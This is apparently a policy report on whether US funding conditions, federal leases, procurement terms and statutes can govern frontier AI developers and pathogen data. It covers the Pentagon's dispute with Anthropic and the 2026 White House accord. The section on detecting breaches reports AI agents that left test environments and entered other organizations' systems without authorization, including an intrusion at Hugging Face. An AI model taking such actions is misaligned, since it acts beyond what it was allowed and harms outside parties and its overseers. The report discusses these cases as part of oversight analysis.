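| 0 | Anything not listed below; most biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
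| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users must prove who they are |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

At the higher levels, scientists would bring their software to the data and take away only results the operator had checked. The operator would also stop them from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

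Some evidence suggests that controlling data would limit what models can do. The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain viral data out of training, and the models performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers later trained Evo 2 further on data from 110 harmful viruses that infect people, and that it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Leaving data out of training therefore offers limited protection if others can download both the model and the data.

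Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that they based their levels on the assumption that the greatest danger will come from data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour. Some models, however, predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the lower levels would need tighter controls.

The proposal would not leave enforcement to research institutions. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that NIH, as the funder, or the institutions' own committees are objective enough about the risks. They conclude that "end-to-end self-regulation is likely inappropriate". They also object to vague tests such as "reasonably anticipated" and to NIH's handling of human genetic data, where researchers can wait months for a decision and have little chance of appeal.

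Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write precise rules. Scientists would still classify their own data first, and institutional or regional committees would check their classifications, so some self-review would remain. But the committees would have less room for judgment, the Board would handle the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

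The Board's rules would also bind companies without NIH grants, because so much pathogen and model research happens outside funded institutions. Bloomfield and colleagues would accept NIH rules only as a stopgap if Congress did not act quickly.

Even the stopgap could affect some private developers. Suppose an NIH-funded laboratory measures how thousands of mutations change a virus's ability to infect human cells. If NIH required the laboratory to keep the results in a secure environment, an AI company would have to accept the access terms to train a model on them, even if it had no grant. The DNA purchasing rules similarly influence suppliers through their customers. But a company that measured the mutations in its own laboratory could use the results as it liked.

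The proposal also excludes existing data, and American rules would not bind developers abroad. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The analysis examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail, and 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A new grant condition could not recall copies already downloaded, though it might keep new data from being used to improve them.

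### Public computing

University researchers rarely have enough computing power to train large models. In January 2024 NSF and other agencies began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives approved projects free access to computers, data and AI models. Most users work at universities or non-profit organizations, but small companies with federal grants can also apply. Applicants describe their project and the resources they need, and reviewers decide whether to support it. Users must accept the terms of the facility or company that provides the resource.

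In January 2023, the federal task force that designed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) recommended an ethics review of proposed research, covering its effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also recommended training users in responsible research. The NAIRR pilot's first call for projects favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but that preference did not require every user to work safely. A project on crop yields, for example, could win computing time without showing that nobody could misuse its model.

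Access to public computing could come with a strict condition, because an operator can cut off a user's account immediately, while a funder may spend months trying to recover a grant. The operator can also see how much computing a project uses, but this alone doesn't reveal what the user is training. These advantages matter little for frontier AI developers, which rent or build their own data centres. Several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the NAIRR pilot as contributors, and terms for users do not bind a company that donates access to its models.

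### Data centres on federal land

Large data centres need land, electricity and permits, and the federal government controls some of each. On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for data centres capable of training frontier models. Companies would compete for the sites and aim to have the data centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

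Biden offered the companies no subsidy. They had to pay fair market value for the land, along with the costs of environmental reviews, power and transmission. The advantage was access to a suitable site and a chance to build on it quickly. In return, the departments were to write several security and evaluation terms into the leases, where they judged this consistent with national security or the public interest:

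- Companies had to follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which covered model weights as well as buildings.
- The owner or operator of the data centre had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, to facilitate research and evaluations of the models' risks.
- Companies had to report their investors, and limit the involvement of anyone the departments considered a security risk.
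- The operator had to help the government assess the models' implications for national security at regular intervals, and offer access for national security uses on terms no worse than market rates.
- The operator had to plan how to offer spare computing capacity to start-ups and small firms.

These terms came closer to regulating frontier AI than any grant condition. They applied to models that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, or in the course of work there. A model trained in a developer's own data centre would have come under the evaluation agreement if the developer then ran copies on the leased federal land, but not if it kept the model away from the site.

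The evaluation terms set no standard that a model had to meet and gave the institute no power to delay a release. The order also allowed one company to own a data centre and another to operate it, so the owner might have signed an agreement to evaluate models that belonged to the operator. The owner would then have needed its own contract with the operator to carry out the agreement.

No company is known to have signed a lease on these terms. On 23 July 2025, President Trump revoked the order with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order offers more than the old one did, directing officials to make federal land available and to arrange financial support for large data centre projects, possibly including loans, grants and tax incentives. It contains no evaluation terms, although military leases remain subject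 to security considerations.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified revoking Biden's order by saying it would have "saddled" data centres with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The old order did require new clean power and favour high labour standards, but the complaint did not concern protecting model weights or testing for dangerous capabilities. Trump could have removed the clean power requirements and kept the security terms. Biden had put both in one order, which made it easy for Trump to discard them together.

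The government went on to offer the land. The day after the revocation, the Energy Department named four sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, according to Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands* (2025). In October the Air Force invited companies to lease underused land on some of its bases, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. Either department could still negotiate an evaluation clause into a lease, but the president no longer directs them to do so.

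### Rules for buying AI

Agencies also set terms when they buy AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending for the White House, issued two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Under M-25-21, an agency must test an AI system and assess its likely effects before relying on it for a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or safety. The agency must also provide human oversight and monitor the system afterwards. Under M-25-22, purchase contracts must bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's consent, and must allow the agency to keep testing what it has bought.

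These rules can bind a frontier AI developer that sells to the government, but they mostly concern one use of one product. An agency that buys a model to sort benefit claims can demand evidence that the model sorts them fairly. The memoranda don't require the developer to show that it keeps the model's weights secure or that the same model won't help another customer make a weapon. They also exclude national security systems, including most of the military uses that have caused the sharpest disagreements.

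Later contract terms have moved in a different direction. On the day he signed the data centre order, Trump also signed an executive order telling agencies to buy only large language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An OMB memorandum of December 2025, M-26-04, explained how to put these principles into contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor breaks these terms, the vendor may have to pay for taking the model out of service. A summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*, concluded that the administration wanted to achieve American dominance in AI and to define the values that govern how AI systems operate.

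In January 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went further with a new AI strategy that called for contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the models it bought. A developer that prohibits some lawful uses would have to drop those restrictions to make the sale.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon was already using Claude under a special usage policy for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in its court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it had agreed to drop every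 restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should make the final decision. Defence officials thought the law should determine what the military may do, and that a supplier should not be able to withhold a tool during an operation because it disapproved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible.

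After negotiations failed in February 2026, the government did far more than end the contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead used a rarely invoked statute.

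The threat to Anthropic therefore extended beyond one contract, because a cloud provider or aircraft maker that sold to the Pentagon might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. NIH uses a similar method when it threatens all of a university's recombinant DNA funding over one privately funded experiment, but it does so to enforce safety rules. The Pentagon used its purchasing power against a developer that kept two restrictions the department did not want.

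Other developers were willing to supply the department. OpenAI announced an agreement within about a day of the February order. The company accepted lawful use as the general standard, though it said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. This competition weakens a developer's bargaining position, because a buyer that refuses one company's terms can turn to another.

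Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again in August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights, and struck down one of the designations. She wrote that the government's actions came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She saw no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

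The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

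Most of the argument concerned what counts as a supply chain risk. The statute covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorized. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but held that the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

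The majority's reading could affect any developer whose model refuses certain requests. All the leading developers train their models to decline some tasks, and a refusal that prevents misuse by the public might also frustrate a military user. A developer could reduce the legal risk by removing such refusals from the version it sells to the government, but it would then have to keep anyone else from obtaining that version. Anthropic argues that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The government disagrees, and told the court in November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

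The September ruling is narrower than the original orders. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and Judge Lin's decision against the other designation remained in effect. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. As of early December, no decision on the request is known.

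Congress could use military purchasing to ask for more safety instead of fewer restrictions. A Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA concerns incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. A reporting duty would conflict less with the Pentagon's position than a limit on use, because it would give officials information without restricting how they use a model.

### Who is bound

The table compares the groups that each set of terms binds, or would have bound.

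| Terms | Academics | Small firms | Frontier AI developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Stanford researchers who want the institute's money | No | No | Introduced by 2021 |
| Horizon Europe ethics appraisal | For funded projects | For projects they join | For projects they join | In force |
| Pathogen data rules set by NIH | If NIH funds them, or if they use controlled data | If NIH funds them, or if they use controlled data | If NIH funds them, or if they use controlled data | Proposed as a stopgap |
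| Pathogen data rules set by Congress | If they produce or use controlled data | If they produce or use controlled data | If they produce or use controlled data | Proposed |
| NAIRR access terms | As users | As users, if they hold federal grants | Not as contributors | Pilot began in 2024 |
| Leases under Executive Order 14141 | Unlikely | If they leased a site, alone or in a consortium | For models developed, run or stored at the site | Revoked in July 2025 |
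| OMB purchasing rules | Only if they sell AI to an agency | If they sell AI to an agency | For the products they sell | In force; national security systems excluded |
| Pentagon demand for all lawful uses | Only if they sell AI to the department | If they sell AI to the department | If they sell AI to the department | One designation of Anthropic upheld, the other struck down; rehearing request undecided when last reported |

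## Whether funding conditions can govern privately funded frontier AI

NIH's method works on a university because the university needs the money, works under one roof and can't easily move its laboratories. A frontier AI developer differs on each of these points. Anyone who wants to extend the method to such companies has to defend six premises:

1. Developers want something from the government enough to accept safety terms in return.
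2. The terms can cover all of a developer's relevant work, whoever pays for it.
3. Officials can write the standard precisely enough for both sides to know what would break it.
4. Someone other than the developer can detect a breach.
5. Governments will keep the terms when the people in charge change.
6. The developers that decline will leave a gap small enough to tolerate.

The argument can sometimes hold even if one of its premises is false. For example, if officials could write only part of the standard precisely, they could still attach that part to a contract.

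### What developers want from the government

These companies have little to gain from research grants. US agencies outside defence have spent a few billion dollars a year on AI research, much of it at universities and government laboratories. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the *Financial Times* compiled after first-quarter earnings. Even a federal total of $5 billion would be less than 1 percent of that. The comparison is rough, since capital spending buys buildings and chips, some of them for ordinary cloud customers, while grants mostly pay for scientists, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

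Federal money also appears small next to the developers' own income. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Neither figure is audited. If the first is about right, the entire $200 million Pentagon contract that Anthropic signed in 2025 was worth little more than a day's revenue.

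The earlier calculation for a university and a small company also applies to a developer. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a month, and the terms require it to delay one new model by 30 days for outside testing. If the delay costs 5 percent of that month's revenue, compliance costs $250 million. The values below are illustrative and assume that a developer caught cheating loses the whole benefit.

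| What the government offers | Value to the developer | Value minus compliance cost | Accepts? | Chance of detection needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | $10 million | −$240 million | No | Impossible |
| Defence contract | $200 million | −$50 million | No | Impossible |
| Sales tax exemption of 6% on $10 billion of equipment | $600 million | $350 million | Yes | Above 42% |
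| Data centre site with power, six months early | $2 billion | $1.75 billion | Yes | Above 12.5% |

The defence contract is worth less to the developer than the table suggests, because the developer has to do the work to earn the $200 million. The tax exemption is more promising. Many states already exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, usually with no requirements for the models that will run on it. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would make tax benefits for data centres depend on efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress could attach a safety standard in the same way, and the benefit would be large enough to influence a developer.

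But the best evidence that developers will accept terms concerns permission to sell, not funding. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. OpenAI said the government had requested this. About two weeks after the limited release, Axios reported that officials had cleared a broad launch.

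This all happened under a review programme that was officially voluntary. Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, which is plausible, though OpenAI said only that it had received a request. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* likewise suggested that participation might be nearly mandatory in practice, because companies that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

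The things developers most want from the government are permissions. A company can turn down a grant and carry on as before, but an order to stop selling its newest model would disrupt its business. Officials who use the power to block sales to impose safety terms are regulating the company, and they need the legal authority to regulate it.

### Covering all of a developer's work

Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions is an early example of a technology company working outside research rules that bind universities. The main US rules on research with human volunteers, known as the Common Rule, apply mostly to federally funded research. In *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock describe how Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Some saw fewer cheerful posts and others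 fewer gloomy ones, and the mood of their own posts shifted very slightly to match. Facebook did not ask them to join an experiment, relying instead on the data policy that everyone accepts when opening an account.

Two of the three authors had worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had collected the data and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. After a public outcry, the journal's editor published an expression of concern, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Cornell first announced that the US Army had helped fund the work, then corrected itself and said the study had received no outside funding. As with the Boston University coronavirus experiments, whether the rules applied could have depended on who funded the work.

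Facebook later set up an internal research review whose terms it could change. A 2002 Maryland law goes further by applying the Common Rule to anyone who does research on human subjects in the state, much as Cambridge did with the NIH Guidelines. Two law professors argued that Facebook had broken the Maryland law.

A frontier AI developer could avoid a narrow condition even more easily. Purchase terms usually apply to the product being bought, so a standard in a federal contract might cover only the version of a model that an agency buys. But developers also train, test and use models that no customer has seen. The AI agents that left their test environments in 2026 did so during evaluations, before any purchase terms would have applied to them.

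Officials could copy the institution-wide clause in the NIH Guidelines. A developer that accepted a federal site might then have to apply the standard to every frontier model that it or its affiliates trained, tested or ran, regardless of who paid. Including affiliates would matter because a developer often rents its computers from another company, which may be the one receiving the land or the tax exemption. An agreement with that company would bind the developer only if it required the company to pass on the terms.

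As in biology, such a clause would be easier to defend in court if it governed conduct, such as guarding model weights, than if it controlled what a model may output to private customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the First Amendment protects the many ways people express themselves when they develop and use AI. It worries that a future administration could punish a company for a model that officials consider "too woke". The company could use the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling on the AIDS funding pledge to argue against a funding condition of that kind.

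### Containment levels and capability thresholds

A university that agrees to work at biosafety level 3 knows roughly what its laboratory needs, including inward airflow, self-closing doors and safety cabinets for open work with the biological agent. Frontier AI developers have adopted a similar idea. Anthropic loosely modelled its 2023 AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels, and OpenAI grades certain dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A capability threshold is the point at which a model can do something harmful enough that its developer promises stronger safeguards.

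| | Biological containment level | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | The agent and the planned procedure | What the model can do |
| Known | Usually before work begins | After tests, during or after training |
| Set by | Federal guidance and the institution's committee | Each developer |
| Requires | Specified rooms, equipment and practices | Safeguards that the developer selects |
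| An outsider can check by | Inspecting the laboratory and its records | Testing the model and its safeguards |

The biggest difference is that a virologist can look up the Risk Group of H5N1 before she starts work, but a developer has to build a model to find out what it can do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described dangerous capabilities that appear unexpectedly and that tests may miss. They also wrote that nobody yet had a robust and comprehensive set of tests for these capabilities, and that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Evaluators have many more tests now, but a test that finds no dangerous capability still shows only that the model didn't display one under the conditions they tried.

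Biology has the same difficulty with novel organisms, and the 2026 federal policy leaves "substantial risk" undefined. Imprecision therefore doesn't rule out a funding condition, but it makes disputes likely, and a developer with good lawyers would exploit any ambiguity.

The federal government's standard for frontier AI can't serve as an ordinary award term because it is unpublished, so other applicants, courts and the public can't tell what it requires. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump asked developers to give officials access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, with a classified benchmark determining which models qualify (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*). Officials finalized the details of the framework in August but had not released them a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for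 testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who may see it. Secrecy may be reasonable for a test of hacking ability, since publishing the test would help developers train for it.

Officials could avoid the hardest measurements by writing terms about what the developer does. The terms could require the developer to keep records of what its agents do in tests, let a named evaluator examine a model before employees use it widely, and notify an agency within 24 hours of learning that an agent had entered a system without permission. An inspector could check each of these without deciding how dangerous the model was. But a developer could meet all of the terms and still release a dangerous model. The problem is milder in biosafety, because a sealed cabinet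 reduces exposure to nearly any microbe, while nobody knows of a safeguard that works on nearly any model.

The amount of computing used to train a model offers a simple test of which developers to cover, though not of what they should have to do. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with this measure, and the European Union has done so in its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate a model's total in advance. But better data and methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss more of the models it should cover.

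### Who would notice a breach

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have acknowledged incidents in which their models went beyond a test environment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and also mentions the incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

In the best-known case, outsiders knew something was wrong before the developer did. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its later technical report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organizations in tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported.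 In that case, the public learned of the breaches from the developer, and of some only months later.

The victim of an intrusion may notice it and complain, but many other breaches would have no victim to report them. If a developer skipped a required test, let a model do research with less supervision than promised, or misreported a score, probably nobody outside the company would know unless an employee spoke up. To detect such breaches, a funder would need its own inspectors, or auditors it could trust.

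The United States has few such inspectors. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular models. Two former officials said its staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. That might bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings.

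*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites an observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a centre that reviewed every model would have roughly two under review at any time if each review took 30 days, and six if each took 90. If the centre spent its entire budget on these reviews, it would have a little over $400,000 for each. A grant condition could add money for testing or charge the developer for it, but someone would still have to find the specialists.

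Private auditors could do part of the oversight. In a September accord with the White House, six companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and agree with it on the scope of the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid displeasing the company. Universities that hire outside firms as biosafety committees create a similar incentive. An agency could weaken this incentive by choosing the auditor itself, or by requiring the auditor to send the full report to the government as well as to the client.

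Even a well-paid auditor may struggle to assess frontier models. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, says more powerful models are harder to oversee because it's getting harder to understand "why they're doing what they're doing" (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). Her organization has an interest in demand for audits, but her point is as much an argument against audits as for them.

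Reporting duties might help. In October, a new federal task force told developers to report incidents and warned that failing to take responsibility would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear who would judge a company that kept quiet. According to the Cato Institute, no particular agency is responsible for evaluating whether developers keep their commitments, and no threshold marks a failure. Cato also cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI over the July intrusion. Unlike a funder, the commission can demand documents from a company that has never taken a federal grant.

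### Terms that outlast an administration

NIH's Guidelines have lasted through nine presidents, so a funding condition can be durable. But scientists had asked for these rules, and few politicians had any reason to fight over them.

Frontier AI policy has been much less settled, even within one administration. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order early in his second term. In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The White House instead drafted an order for voluntary review, then cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the decision partly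 to a call that morning from his former AI adviser, David Sacks.

The cancelled order had expressly ruled out licensing. It reportedly allowed up to 90 days for review, which the version Trump signed on 2 June cut to 30. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) still describes the signed order as a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything likely to slow the industry. The export controls on Anthropic followed ten days later and were far more forceful than anything in the order.

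These reversals make it risky to rely on terms that a president can set alone. A developer may spend a year preparing for a standard that then disappears, as happened to some DNA suppliers, while one that waits may lose nothing. A long lease would be more stable than an executive order because a later administration could not change it without the developer's agreement. That administration could still decline to enforce the lease, however, and the developer would have little reason to object.

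Terms can also stay in force but come to serve a different purpose. Emil Michael, a senior official on the federal task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute, but nobody has defined cooperation. The Center for American Progress, which is on the opposite side from Cato in most American political debates, describes a hypothetical president who lets one party's national committee use the newest models before an election and denies them to the other party's. Officials with a general power to attach conditions could also use it to make a developer drop its own restrictions, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

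### The developers that decline

Frontier AI is easier to cover than private biology because few companies develop it. Nobody knows how many unfunded laboratories work on dangerous pathogens, whereas Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all signed the September accord. Conditions that reached these six would cover most American frontier development. The Center for American Progress also lists Microsoft as a developer of frontier models, along with the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

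Having few developers also has a disadvantage. If each of six developers independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a condition, the chance that all six would accept it would be only about 53 percent (0.9⁶). In reality, developers watch one another, so one refusal could encourage others to refuse, and near-universal acceptance could put pressure on the last holdout.

Whether one developer's refusal matters depends on the harm. Covering five developers out of six achieves most of the aim if the aim is to reduce the number of unreliable products, but a single developer that releases a model that helps build a biological weapon may be enough to defeat an effort to keep such models from everyone. Anderljung and colleagues give several examples of how quickly abilities spread. Researchers could apply for access to Meta's LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted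 its weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. DeepMind had built a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Training a leading model is expensive, but running a copy costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can create one.

A developer that declines may also gain business if customers move to whoever releases first. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favour early government access to models, acknowledge that companies that take part release their models later than those that don't. The biology rules seldom had this effect, since virologists without federal grants don't usually take customers from those who have them.

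American funding conditions and statutes have little power over developers abroad. They could affect a foreign company that wanted American customers, land or chips, but would not affect one that served only its home market.

### Company frameworks, the accord and binding law

Funding conditions compete with three existing ways of setting rules. The oldest is the safety framework that a developer writes for itself. A framework can cover everything a company does and draw on its engineers' knowledge, both of which are difficult for a funder. But the company can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new version, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning is understandable, since a pause by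 one developer may hand the lead to a less careful one, but this is also an argument for a rule that binds all developers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is also voluntary and creates no legal duties, but under it six companies make the same promises. Each is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the results. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. According to the accord's text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

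On 3 December the administration and the companies added dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to hire its auditor, form its internal team and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, but the six standards still vary in how demanding they are, and an auditor could start work a month before the internal standards are due.

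| Approach | Whom it binds | Main penalty for a breach | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company that wrote it | None that the company can't waive | In use |
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | None stated | Auditors due by 31 December |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines for these models available since August |
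| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers whose models reach New York | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's fines could change a developer's calculation. The maximum fine, 3 percent of $65 billion, would be $1.95 billion, so a developer facing the $250 million compliance cost used above would comply if it thought the chance of that fine exceeded about 13 percent. A developer that chooses to do business in Europe is subject to these fines even if it accepts no funding.

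A statute isn't necessarily stronger than a funding condition, however. The fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act would equal about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. Losing a federal data centre site would worry a developer far more than that fine. The Act may still change behaviour, because it requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and most companies don't like to break a law openly. Unlike New York's law, Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits, but only from 2028.

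Congress has passed nothing comparable. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

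Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent organizations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human supervision of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, or in December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027.

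### Conditions as a first step

Supporters of funding conditions can cite that delay as a strong argument for them. An agency can add a testing clause to the next lease or contract it signs without needing a majority in Congress, and if the clause works badly, it can write a better one for the following lease. Developers also have little ground for complaint, since they are free to turn down the land.

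Early funding conditions could also develop the rules and expertise that a later law would need. Cambridge could regulate private laboratories in 1977 partly because NIH had already written the rules. Anderljung and colleagues, whose contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought self-regulation would not be enough for frontier models, but they expected voluntary standards and certification to build expertise and institutions that formal regulation could draw on. They also suggested that governments use their purchasing rules to create demand for independent testing. A testing firm with three years of federal contracts would be better prepared for compulsory audits than one founded after the law passed.

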